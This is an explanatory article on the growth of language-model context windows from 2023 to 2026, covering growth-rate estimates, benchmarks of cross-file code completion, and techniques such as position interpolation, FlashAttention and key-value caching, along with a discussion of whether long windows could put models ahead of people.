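# Context-window growth in language models from 2023 to 2025, and whether it could put AI ahead of people

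## What a context window is and why its length might matter

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes. Each is about three quarters of an English word, so a window of 4,000 tokens holds about 3,000 words and a window of a million tokens about 750,000. Between 2023 and 2025, the longest windows grew from thousands of tokens to millions. People still outperformed models on large projects in which details in one part depend on details in many others, such as big computer programs, and some people expected longer windows to let models overtake them there.

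### Tokens, context and weights

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters of English. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space in front can be different tokens. The number of tokens in a text also varies with the language and the model, so a million tokens is not quite the same amount of text for every model.

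The window holds much more than the user's question. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, defines it as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. In a working session, that usually means the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, any documents the user has supplied, the conversation so far and the response in progress. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes up room, although Anthropic's software generally drops it from later turns. A long conversation gradually fills the window. When it is full, some chat programs discard the oldest messages, and in other set-ups the model stops writing.

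A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterward. The weights may hold the rules of a programming language and the plot of *The Great Gatsby*, but not a program that somebody wrote yesterday on a private computer. To work with that program, the model needs it in the context window. The model can use material in the window, and even learn from it in a limited way, but the weights don't change and a new session starts without it.

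In *You Exist In The Long Context*, the writer Steven Johnson (2024) describes a test of the difference between a model's weights and its context window. Early in 2024 he gave Google's Gemini model the full text of a history book he had written but not yet published. Some of the historical facts were no doubt already in the weights, but his telling of them could not have been. Johnson asked for places where the author hints at a coming event without saying what it is. Gemini picked out a suitcase in the preface, with something ticking inside, and connected it to the bombing of the New York police headquarters about two hundred pages later. Johnson, who helps develop a Google product built around long contexts, compares the models of 2022 to Henry Molaison, a patient who could form almost no new memories after brain surgery in 1953. Molaison kept his old knowledge and could follow a conversation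 for a short while. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows a limit of longer windows, which let a model follow a longer conversation but don't move anything from the window into the weights.

Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The model computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token, and two more lists, a key and a value, from each token it can look back on. It compares the query with each key to get a score, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It multiplies each value by its token's share and adds the results to get *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *a*ᵢ is the share of token *i* and *v*ᵢ is its value. The model repeats this in successive layers before it chooses the next token. When it is about to write the name of a function, it can give a large share to the line that defines the function,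 even if that line is thousands of tokens back, but it can't give any share to a line outside the window.

### One file or the whole codebase

A longer window might help a model work with a codebase, the full set of source files that make up a program. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a programmer is writing a test for CaseConverter, a piece of code that rewrites names from one style of capitalization into another. The open file suggests that the function under test is called `convert_camel_to_snake`, and a code model called CodeGen writes that name. The guess is sensible but wrong, because another file defines the function as `camel_to_snake`. When that definition is added to its input, the same model, with the same weights, gets the name right.

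Ding and colleagues built a test of about 10,000 such completions from about 1,000 real projects. StarCoder, a larger code model, produced exactly the right Python code in 8.8% of cases when it had only the open file, and in 15.7% when a search program added up to 512 tokens of snippets from other files. The first score is low partly because the test includes only statements that use something defined elsewhere in the project, and leaves out those that a smaller model could complete from the open file. The low second score seems more informative. Even when the search program could use the correct answer to look for relevant snippets, StarCoder reached only 21.0%. Some of the remaining failures come from poor searching, and some occur because the model doesn't use what the search found.

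Small code models still have this problem. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes their failures mainly to missing context, more than to any limit in the models themselves, but its results complicate that diagnosis. In one test, where the model saw only the open file, its best guess at the next line was right 27.6% of the time, but at least one of ten attempts was right 40.3% of the time. On the same tasks, always choosing the best of ten attempts would have improved accuracy several times as much as adding code from other files did. The model could therefore quite often produce the right line without seeing more of the project, but failed to choose it.

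GitHub (2023) explained in May of that year that its coding assistant, Copilot, ran on models that could process about 6,000 characters at a time, or roughly 1,500 tokens. Somebody therefore had to decide which pieces of a project to give the model. The first version of Copilot used only the file the programmer was working on. A later version also searched the programmer's other open files, which raised the rate at which programmers accepted its suggestions by 5% in relative terms. Software selected and ordered the snippets, but the programmer kept the whole project in mind, at least in outline, and knew which files belonged together and opened them.

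Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) estimates that a window of a million tokens can hold a codebase of more than 75,000 lines. When a whole project fits in the window, nobody needs to guess which files matter. In the CaseConverter example, the definition of `camel_to_snake` would already be there, along with every line in the project that uses it. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, a researcher on the project told Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, that the team had "dropped in an entire code base" and the model had written documentation for it. The researcher gave no measure of how accurate the documentation was.

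### Advertised window and effective context length

That a codebase fits does not mean the model can work with all of it equally well. The advertised window is the length a developer states for a model, for example the million tokens that Anthropic gives for Claude Fable 5. It tells a user how much the model will accept. The effective context length is the input length up to which the model still performs a given task at a stated accuracy, and it differs from task to task. Suppose a user needs 90% accuracy from a model with an advertised window of a million tokens. The model might find a particular function name at that rate anywhere in the million, yet trace how a value passes through a dozen files only when the whole input stays under 100,000. It would then have two effective lengths, one for each task, and neither would follow from the advertised figure. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

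Developers acknowledge the gap. Anthropic's guide warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. The company's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the decline as "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff", meaning that models remain highly capable on long inputs but may become less precise at finding information and at reasoning across distant parts of the text. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the million-token window of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models could in theory hold eight copies of the complete codebase of React, a widely used software library, but that the larger window did not guarantee consistent performance.

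### What a reversal would mean

In March 2024, a month after the Gemini announcement, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed long contexts with two AI researchers in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Douglas had worked on Gemini, and so had a stake in the subject, while Bricken worked at Anthropic. Douglas thought long context was "really underhyped". He said that when a model was given millions of tokens about a codebase, its next-token predictions improved by as much as one would normally expect from a far larger model. Patel suggested that models were already "in an important sense, superhuman". He meant that he could not keep a million tokens, such as an entire codebase, in mind while trying to solve a problem, not that models were smarter than people.

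Douglas agreed that this was extremely important, because a model could take in information "in a way you just can't". About ten minutes later he was more guarded. He said that planes fly differently from birds and do things birds cannot. Long context might likewise give models a working memory that people lack and still be "not the key thing towards actual reasoning". But he also thought that the ability to adapt to material in the input, which researchers first noticed in GPT-3, would not have appeared in a model with a tiny window.

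Patel also asked whether long windows would help with assignments that take hours or weeks. Douglas thought the obstacle until then had been reliability. If a model has to get ten steps right to complete a task, and has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it completes the task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. More context improves these odds only if it makes the individual steps more reliable. Patel then said that models were not necessarily at human level in combining ideas, even when they had everything in context, and asked where storing information ends and reasoning begins. Bricken replied that he didn't have a very crisp answer.

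A speaker made a similar remark about 10 million tokens some months earlier, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Future of the Transformer Pt 2 with Trey Kollmer*. The podcast episode dates from about October 2023, since the speakers in *The Future of the Transformer Pt 1 w/ Trey Kollmer* are still looking forward to an OpenAI event on November 6. The Part 2 discussion was about Ring Attention, which spreads the attention computation over many chips so that a model could train on inputs of 10 million tokens, or about 100 books. "I can't hold that," the speaker said, and thought a model that could might start "tipping into superhuman performance of learning things that experts don't know".

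The transcript attributes this remark to the guest, Trey Kollmer, but it is most likely from the host, Nathan Labenz, because the transcript has probably swapped their names. *Hollywood Strike Update and AI Roundup with Trey Kollmer* (2023), an earlier episode, introduces Kollmer as a television writer. But in this transcript, the speaker labelled Labenz wants to load "an entire script" into a model and talks about what the writers' union won for "our scripts", while the speaker labelled Kollmer invites listeners to write to the show.

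It is unclear which speaker made this claim, but it differs from Patel's. The speaker doubted that anyone would use 10 million tokens when running a model day to day, and expected the benefit to come in training, where a model could learn connections between things that are far apart. The other speaker cautioned that someone reading a novel builds up an understanding of it section by section, rather than comparing each word with a name from eighteen chapters earlier. If people handle large bodies of material this way, the number of tokens a model can hold may be a poor guide to whether it handles such material better than they do.

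The speakers didn't develop these remarks into a theory on either podcast, and the idea of a reversal is best treated as a question. It can mean at least three things. The most modest is that models hold more information than people, which is all Patel claimed. One could check this by comparing effective context lengths with what a person can remember. A hard disk also holds more than a person does, but a context window is more interesting because attention lets the model use any part of it when predicting the next token.

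A stronger claim is that models can do more than people with the information they hold. For example, a model with a codebase in its window would be better than the engineers who have maintained it for years at tracing a fault through six files, or at changing one part of the program without breaking another. Evidence for this claim would have to come from such work, and the engineers should have their usual search tools and notes, since nobody maintains a large program from memory. Douglas's doubt about reasoning is relevant to this claim, and Labenz's hope for a model that learns what experts do not know is an ambitious version of it.

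The most far-reaching possibility is that models direct the work while people carry out parts of it. This would reverse the arrangement of 2023, because the model would have the overview, decide what the program needs next, and give people the tasks it could not do, such as asking customers what they want or trying the program on a physical device. Superior ability alone would not bring this about, since a company can choose whether people or a model direct a project regardless of which performs better. Anyone who expects longer windows to lead this far has to assume that whoever holds the whole project in view will do the connected work best, and that whoever does it best will end up directing the rest.

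## How fast context windows grew

In the summer of 2023, Anthropic's Claude had the longest window of any major model, at 100,000 tokens. By August 2025, five large developers offered windows of a million tokens or more, and one of them, Meta, had released a model with an advertised window of 10 million. Growth then almost stopped. The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, and a few smaller companies offer 4 million or 10 million. If windows had kept growing as they did from 2023 to 2025, they would have reached hundreds of millions of tokens, or even billions.

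### Windows from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI offered GPT-4 in mid-2023 with a window of either 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, according to a table of models from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic had already expanded Claude's window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000 on May 11. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) puts *The Great Gatsby* at 72,000 tokens, so the whole novel could now fit in Claude's window.

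OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, with a 128,000-token window, on November 6, according to notes from the podcast Latent Space. Fifteen days later Anthropic raised Claude's window to 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) calls "industry-leading". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that GPT-4 Turbo had taken away one of Claude's main selling points and that Claude was now back in the lead.

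Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on February 15, 2024, with a standard context window of 128,000 tokens. Gartenberg explained that a limited group of developers and business customers could try up to 1 million tokens in a private preview, and Willison (2024) noted that Google had tested up to 10 million in research. At its developer conference in May, Google announced a window of 2 million.

In August 2024 Magic, a startup working on AI for programmers, announced LTM-2-mini, whose window of 100 million tokens was the longest of the period. In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, the company equated this with about 10 million lines of code or 750 novels. Magic said it had trained the model but did not say that customers could use it. Meta did release Llama 4 Scout, with a window of 10 million tokens, in April 2025. Anthropic reached a million tokens with Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025,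 five times its previous limit. Willison welcomed the company "catching up" with OpenAI and Google.

| Date | Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 11, 2023 | Claude | 100,000 | Anthropic |
| June 13, 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,000 or 32,000 | Epoch AI |
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | Latent Space |
| November 21, 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | Anthropic |
| February 15, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 (limited preview) | Willison |
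| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | Latent Space |
| August 2024 | LTM-2-mini | 100,000,000 (announcement only) | Willison |
| April 5, 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | Epoch AI |
| April 14, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,000,000 | Willison |

Some of the dates mark an announcement and others the release of a particular version. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-4 Turbo under April 2024, five months after OpenAI launched it, and the million-token Gemini under May 2024 instead of February. Over a period as short as two years, a shift of a few months noticeably changes the growth rate.

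### Epoch AI's estimate of 30x a year

The best-known growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in mid-2025 that the longest windows had grown about 30x a year since mid-2023. Epoch took the window lengths of 123 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and the release dates from its own database. It then kept only the models whose windows were among the ten longest at release. In its table, 38 models meet that condition.

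Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens is as large as the step from 1 million to 10 million, and a quantity that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line. If *C* is the window length and *t* the date in years, the line is

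log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *bt*

and each year multiplies *C* by 10 to the power *b*. Growth of 30x a year corresponds to a *b* of about 1.48. At that rate, windows double roughly every two and a half months.

The line has an R² of 0.76, so release date accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the logarithms. Models released close together could still differ widely. Among the 38 models, for example, Claude 2 came out in July 2023 with 100,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 2 came out a week later with 4,000.

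Epoch AI used bootstrapping to test how much the estimated rate depends on which models are in the data. It drew 1,000 random samples from the models, with some models appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all, and fitted a new line to each sample. The middle 90% of the resulting rates ranged from 10x to 50x a year, which compounds to between 100x and 2,500x over two years. Growth was therefore very fast, but the estimate of 30x a year is imprecise.

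Fitting the same line to the 38 models in the table reproduces the R² of 0.76 and gives a rate of about 26x a year, which Epoch AI evidently rounded to 30. The rule for choosing models looks questionable at the start of the period, because the data begin in May 2023 and the first ten models therefore qualify regardless of the size of their context windows. Five of those ten could take only 8,000 tokens or fewer. Leaving out all ten makes little difference, though, as the other 28 models give a rate of about 32x a year.

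Epoch AI's trend line follows a leading group of models rather than the single longest window. Of the six models that joined the group in February 2024, four had windows of 32,000 tokens, when Claude already had 200,000. Of the four that joined in January and February 2025, three had windows of 1 million or 2 million tokens. Much of the growth in Epoch AI's estimate therefore comes from other developers catching up with the leader. Users of these models did get longer windows, but the longest window available grew more slowly than the estimate.

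### How much the starting point matters

One can also calculate a rate from two points. Claude's window of 100,000 tokens in May 2023 and Scout's 10 million in April 2025 differ by a factor of 100, and 695 days, or 1.90 years, separate them. The yearly factor is 100 to the power 1/1.90, or about 11. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Other starting points give quite different answers, even with the same end point:

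| Starting point | Window (tokens) | Growth per year up to Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, May 11, 2023 | 100,000 | 11x |
| PaLM 2, May 17, 2023 | 8,000 | 44x |
| GPT-4, June 13, 2023 | 32,000 | 24x |
| Claude 2.1, November 21, 2023 | 200,000 | 17x |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 24, 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6x |

The growth rate is 44x if measured from the release of Google's PaLM 2, but 11x if measured from Anthropic's extension of Claude's window six days earlier. Epoch AI's data start with PaLM 2 and include no version of Claude before July 2023.

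The rates vary so much partly because windows grew in jumps. Claude's grew elevenfold in a day, doubled six months later to 200,000 tokens, stayed there for 21 months, and then grew fivefold. A smooth curve fitted to jumps like these averages a few decisions by a few companies, so including or leaving out any one of them changes the result a good deal.

Over longer periods, growth was much slower. In the blog post *The Context Length Observation*, Rickard considers only OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 with 512 tokens in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and finds that the window doubled every year on average. But GPT-4 had several windows during 2023, and the growth rate depends on which one is used. Its first window, 8,192 tokens, is four doublings from GPT-1's, while 16,384 tokens is five, or exactly one a year. GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens is almost eight doublings, or growth of about 3x a year.

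Rickard then states the observation as a rule modeled on Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that windows also double "approximately every two years", which is half the pace the post has just described. At that pace, OpenAI's models would have had windows of fewer than 3,000 tokens in 2023. The post's own numbers support yearly doubling.

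Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, covers nine years. The paper compares context windows with an estimate of how much text people can take in. It begins with the 512 tokens of the original transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models build, and ends with the 2 million of Grok 4.20, a model that the company xAI released in February 2026. Eliav fits the curve

*C* = 512 · *e*^(*λt*)

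where *t* is the number of years since 2017, and reports that *λ* is 0.59 a year. That amounts to growth of about 80% a year, or a doubling every 14 months.

These figures don't agree with the paper's own data. The window grew by a factor of about 3,906 between 2017 and 2026, which gives a growth rate of 0.92 per year (ln 3,906 ÷ 9), or a doubling every nine months. With a *λ* of 0.59, the curve reaches only about 104,000 tokens in 2026, a twentieth of Grok's window.

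Eliav's 14-month doubling time deserves little weight. A fitted curve need not pass through the last point, but an ordinary least-squares line through the paper's ten yearly values gives a growth rate of about 1.05, well above Eliav's 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.67. Eliav also puts the average gain at 150 million tokens a year, although 2 million tokens over nine years is about 222,000 a year. The yearly values imply a doubling every eight or nine months. Including Scout's 10 million tokens, which Eliav mentions elsewhere, would make the growth faster still.

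After that correction, the estimates conflict less than they seem, because growth was not constant. OpenAI's windows grew from 512 tokens to 4,096 between 2018 and 2022, less than a doubling each year. Epoch AI's estimate covers the two years of fastest growth, while a nine-year average also includes the long, slow early period.

### The trend after 2025

Epoch AI described past growth and didn't project it forward. At 30x a year, a window of two million tokens in May 2024 would grow to 60 million by May 2025 and 1.8 billion by May 2026, enough for 180 million lines of code by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of ten tokens a line. The low end of the interval, 10x a year, gives 200 million tokens in May 2026, and the high end gives 5 billion. The longest windows available in 2026 hold about 10 million tokens, a twentieth of the low-end projection.

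This test is slightly unfair, because Gemini's 2 million tokens were far above the line that Epoch AI had fitted to 38 models. The line passes through only about 200,000 tokens in May 2024 and reaches roughly 140 million two years later, which is the length it implies for a typical model in the leading group. That is still 14 times the longest windows on offer in 2026 and about 140 times the windows of the best models, so growth fell short of the trend by this fairer test too.

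Epoch AI's own table showed signs of this. Between May 2024 and April 2025, no model in it exceeded 2 million tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, had a window of 1 million tokens, half that of Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI also moved to a smaller window. GPT-4.1 had 1 million tokens in April 2025, but GPT-5.2, the company's flagship at the end of that year, had 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. OpenAI evidently had reasons to offer a smaller window than it could, and cost was probably one of them.

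Rickard's yearly doubling has held up better, at least for OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had a window of 128,000 tokens in November 2023, and three doublings from there give 1,024,000 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, has a window of 1,050,000. The match is partly luck, since OpenAI had already reached a million 19 months earlier and had dropped to 400,000 in between.

The slowdown matters more to some arguments about a reversal than to others. Patel's remark that models were in a sense superhuman depended only on a window that could hold a codebase, and a million tokens is enough for many codebases. Other arguments assume that windows will soon hold all of a company's records, or years of a person's working life, which would take much longer windows. The trend from 2023 to 2025 seemed to put these within a year or two's reach, but it no longer supports that expectation.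 Eliav mentions industry talk of trillion-token windows but adds that nobody has demonstrated one.

### Windows in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 have context windows of almost the same length. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), has a window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Its predecessor, released in September, had the same window, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's documentation lists the same figure for a series of earlier models going back to Claude Opus 4.6. The company has therefore improved its models repeatedly since August 2025 without lengthening the window.

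GPT-6.2 Astra's context window of 1,050,000 tokens includes both the input and the model's answer. The input can be up to 922,000 tokens and the answer up to 128,000, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's page for the preceding model, lists the same limits.

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced the general release of Google's latest top model on November 10. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* describes Carbon as a version of Gemini 4 Argon that thinks longer before it answers but has the same context window, so this improvement also came from something other than a longer context window.

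Chinese developers have also settled on windows of a million tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, has a window of that size, according to Kimi's technical blog, and so does Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

Million-token windows have gone from rare to ordinary. In May 2024, Google's models were the only ones in Epoch AI's table that had them. Alibaba followed in November 2024, Meta and OpenAI in April 2025, and Anthropic that August. By the fall of 2026, even Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, had a million-token window in the company's chat apps, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. This matters more to most users than the record for the largest window, since few of them would ever have used the model that held it.

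Users don't always get the advertised million tokens, though. The same Anthropic page lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in the chat apps, half of what developers get when they connect their own software to the model. Users may also have to wait. Anthropic announced a million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 but, as Willison recorded, didn't make that length generally available until March 13, 2026, for its then current models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

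Longer windows now come mainly from small companies that specialize in them. In July 2026 the startup Refiant launched Protea, a family of models with a window of up to 10 million tokens. Refiant considers this among the largest windows ever publicly available, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). Mirendil's Fern also has a window of 10 million tokens. Subquadratic's SubQ Savant has 4 million, according to the company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (December 2, 2026). None of the three exceeds the window Meta advertised for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025.

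## How windows were lengthened and what length costs

A model trained on short texts breaks down on longer ones because they contain positions absent from its training. Longer inputs also take more computation to read and more memory to store. In 2023 researchers found ways around the position problem that took little computation. Long inputs now need much less computation and memory than they did then, but the remaining requirements explain much of why flagship models have stayed near a million tokens.

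### Position

Attention adds up values according to their shares, and a sum comes out the same in any order. A model therefore needs some mark of where each token stands if it is to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Most current models use rotary position encoding. It splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow, like the hand of a clock. Before the model compares a query with a key, it turns every arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position *m*:

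angle of pair *j* = *m* · 10,000^(−2*j*/*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in the query. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses LLaMA models in which *d* is 128, which makes 64 pairs. The fastest arrow turns about 57 degrees per token and completes a circle every 6.3 tokens. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete one. Only the difference between two tokens' angles affects their score, so tokens 500 and 510 relate exactly as tokens 10 and 20 do.

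The formula gives an angle for every position, but these LLaMA models still failed on inputs longer than the 2,048 tokens Meta had trained them on. Their perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is in effect guessing among, rose from about 7 to more than 1,000, no better than an untrained model. Chen and colleagues found that a question at position 3,000 went wrong even when the answer was at position 2,900, although a model could in principle ignore whatever lies too far back and use the rest.

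Their explanation is that the score varies with distance as a sum of 64 waves. Training keeps the sum moderate up to a distance of 2,048 but does nothing to limit it beyond that. In an example they computed, a curve that stayed between about −1 and 1 within the trained range exceeded 8,000 outside it. Since the shares must add up to 1, a token with a score that large takes practically all of the total and leaves almost nothing for the token with the answer. Longer inputs also turn many of the slower arrows to angles that did not occur in training, because by the formula above, 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle within 2,048 tokens.

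Simply training further on longer texts helped very little. After more than 10,000 batches, the usable window had grown from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. Chen and colleagues instead squeezed the new positions into the old range, a method they call position interpolation. If *L* is the trained length and *L*′ the new one, the token at position *m* gets the position

*m*′ = *m* · *L* / *L*′

A window can be stretched from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens by dividing every position by 4. Token 6,000 moves to position 1,500 and the next token to 1,500.25. The model wasn't trained on fractional positions, but the waves that encode position are smooth, so the attention score at 1,500.25 must be close to the scores at 1,500 and 1,501. After about 1,000 steps of further training, the models handled 32,768 tokens. The smallest model's perplexity fell from 7.23 with 2,048 tokens of context to 6.77 with all 32,768,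 so the extra text improved its predictions. The original model's perplexity was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens, so stretching the window made predictions only slightly worse on short texts.

Dividing every position by the same number does blur the difference between neighbors. At a stretch of 32x, the fastest arrow turns less than 2 degrees from one token to the next, where it used to turn 57. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, put the practical limit of plain interpolation at about 8x, although Chen and colleagues had reported good results at 16x. YaRN treats fast and slow arrows differently. Let *r* be the number of full turns an arrow makes within the trained window, and *s* the stretch factor. For the Llama models, an arrow with *r* above 32 keeps its speed, because the model has met all its angles many times over. An arrow with *r* below 1 slows down by the full factor *s*, just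 as in plain interpolation. In between, YaRN multiplies the speed by

(1 − *γ*)/*s* + *γ*, where *γ* = (*r* − 1)/31

The table applies both methods to a model with a trained window of 4,096 tokens, such as Llama 2, and a stretch of 32x.

| Arrow | Turns within 4,096 tokens | Tokens per turn, original | Plain interpolation | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 652 | 6.3 | 201 | 6.3 |
| Middle | 6.5 | 628 | 20,106 | about 3,080 |
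| Slowest | 0.08 | 54,410 | 1.74 million | 1.74 million |

YaRN also multiplies all the scores by a constant, (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², or about 1.8 at this stretch, which concentrates attention on the best matches. Peng and colleagues found the constant by testing which value gave the lowest perplexity. They extended two Llama 2 models to 128,000 tokens with 600 training steps on book passages of 64,000 tokens, so the models worked at twice the length of those passages.

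A cruder alternative is to change the 10,000 in the formula. Meta raised it to a million for Code Llama, its 2023 model for programmers, which slows the already slow arrows the most. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, lists 500,000 for the largest Llama 3 model. With that base and a head size of 128, the slowest arrow takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn.

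### Computation

In the March 2024 interview with Patel, Bricken recalled that before Anthropic's 100,000-token window came out, everyone repeated the soundbite that long windows were impossible because attention's computation grows quadratically with length. The premise was correct, because a model reading *n* tokens compares each one with itself and every token before it, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs. That is about 8.6 billion pairs for 131,072 tokens and 550 billion for 1,048,576, so eight times the length takes 64 times the work. The model also repeats this work many times, because each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries.

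Generating a token takes less computation than reading a long prompt. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache, so for each new token it has to compare only one new query per head with the *n* stored keys. The work per generated token is therefore proportional to *n*, not *n*². Douglas made this point to Patel in response to the common complaint about how much computation attention takes during use.

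Douglas also said that attention is a small part of the computation until inputs are quite long. Each layer also has a block that processes every token separately, and its computation per token is the same at any length. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions needed to estimate the length at which attention overtakes the rest of the computation. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, 126 layers and a width of 16,384 numbers per token. Each new token needs about one multiplication per weight, or 405 billion. Attention adds about 2 × 126 × 16,384, or 4.1 million, multiplications for every token already in the window, half to compare the query with the keys and half to weight the values. The two amounts are equal at about 98,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens attention adds only 8% to the computation, and at a million it takes ten times as much as everything else. For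 the version with 8 billion weights, the same calculation gives a crossover at about 30,000 tokens. The quadratic growth of attention was therefore not much of an obstacle to the windows of 2023, but it is a serious one at a million tokens.

What did hold back early models was moving data. The standard program for attention writes the full table of scores, *n* rows by *n* columns, to the main memory of the graphics processor (GPU) and then reads it back. For 100,000 tokens, at two bytes a score, that is 20 GB for a single head. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided ever storing the table. A GPU also has a little memory on the processor itself, about ten times as fast as the main memory but far smaller. Their program loads a block of keys and values into it, computes the scores for a block of queries, and keeps only a weighted average *o* and the total weight *w*. When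 it has worked through two blocks, the result for both together is

(*w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

and it carries on like this to the end of the text. The answer is exactly the one the standard program would give. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic, because it recomputes some results it could have stored, but it moved 4.4 GB of data where the standard program moved 40.3 GB, and it finished in 7.3 milliseconds where the standard program took 41.7. The extra memory it needs grows in proportion to *n*. The arithmetic still grows with *n*².

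Ring Attention, the method behind the podcast talk of 10 million tokens, extends the same idea to many chips. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, cut the input into as many blocks as there are chips and arranged the chips in a ring. Each chip keeps its own queries and computes attention for the keys and values it currently has, while sending them to the next chip and receiving another set from the previous one. After a full round, it has compared its queries with every key. The transfers add no time as long as the computation takes longer than they do, which requires blocks of about 1,000 tokens on chips with fast connections and about 24,500 on chips with slow ones.

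With 32 GPUs, Liu and colleagues could train a model of 7 billion weights on about 4 million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for the best earlier method. The maximum grows in proportion to the number of chips, so a company with enough of them can have almost any window length. But the arithmetic grows faster than the window, so doubling both the tokens and the chips doubles the work each chip does.

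### Memory

The key-value cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and normally uses two bytes per number. Its cache therefore takes up 516,096 bytes, or about 0.52 MB, per token. At about four characters per token, the cache is over 100,000 times as large as the text.

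At a million tokens this cache takes up 516 GB, and at 100 million about 52 TB. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies used in 2024, has 80 GB of memory, so a 100-million-token cache would need about 645 of them. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) gives 638 because it rounds the cache down to 51 TB. All of these chips would serve one user, because customers can share a copy of the model's weights but each customer's document needs its own cache.

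Small models also need a lot of memory for long windows. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, according to *CompKV* (2026). When its window of 131,072 tokens is full, the cache takes 17 GB, slightly more than the model's weights at two bytes each. In January 2025, Alibaba released two small Qwen models with million-token windows. Willison noted that at full length, the model with 7 billion weights needed at least 120 GB of GPU memory and the one with 14 billion needed at least 320 GB.

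Magic said its model, LTM-2-mini, needed only a small fraction of one H100's memory for a context of 100 million tokens, and that its mechanism used about a thousandth as much computation as Llama's attention for each new token. The company did not explain how. *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026) describes the company as having gone silent after the announcement. Nobody outside Magic can tell whether it solved the memory problem or how any solution affected the model's ability.

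### Cheaper kinds of attention

Most of the published methods save memory or computation by giving up some of what full attention can do. Sharing key-value heads gives up the least. The largest Llama 3 model has 128 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each group of 16 query heads uses the same keys and values. Without sharing, its cache would be 16 times as large, or 8.3 TB for a million tokens. The Qwen3 models of 2025 also share key-value heads. Heads in a group can still use different queries, but they can't each have their own keys and values. Sharing doesn't change the number of comparisons. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), it adds to the benefit of FlashAttention because there is less data to move.

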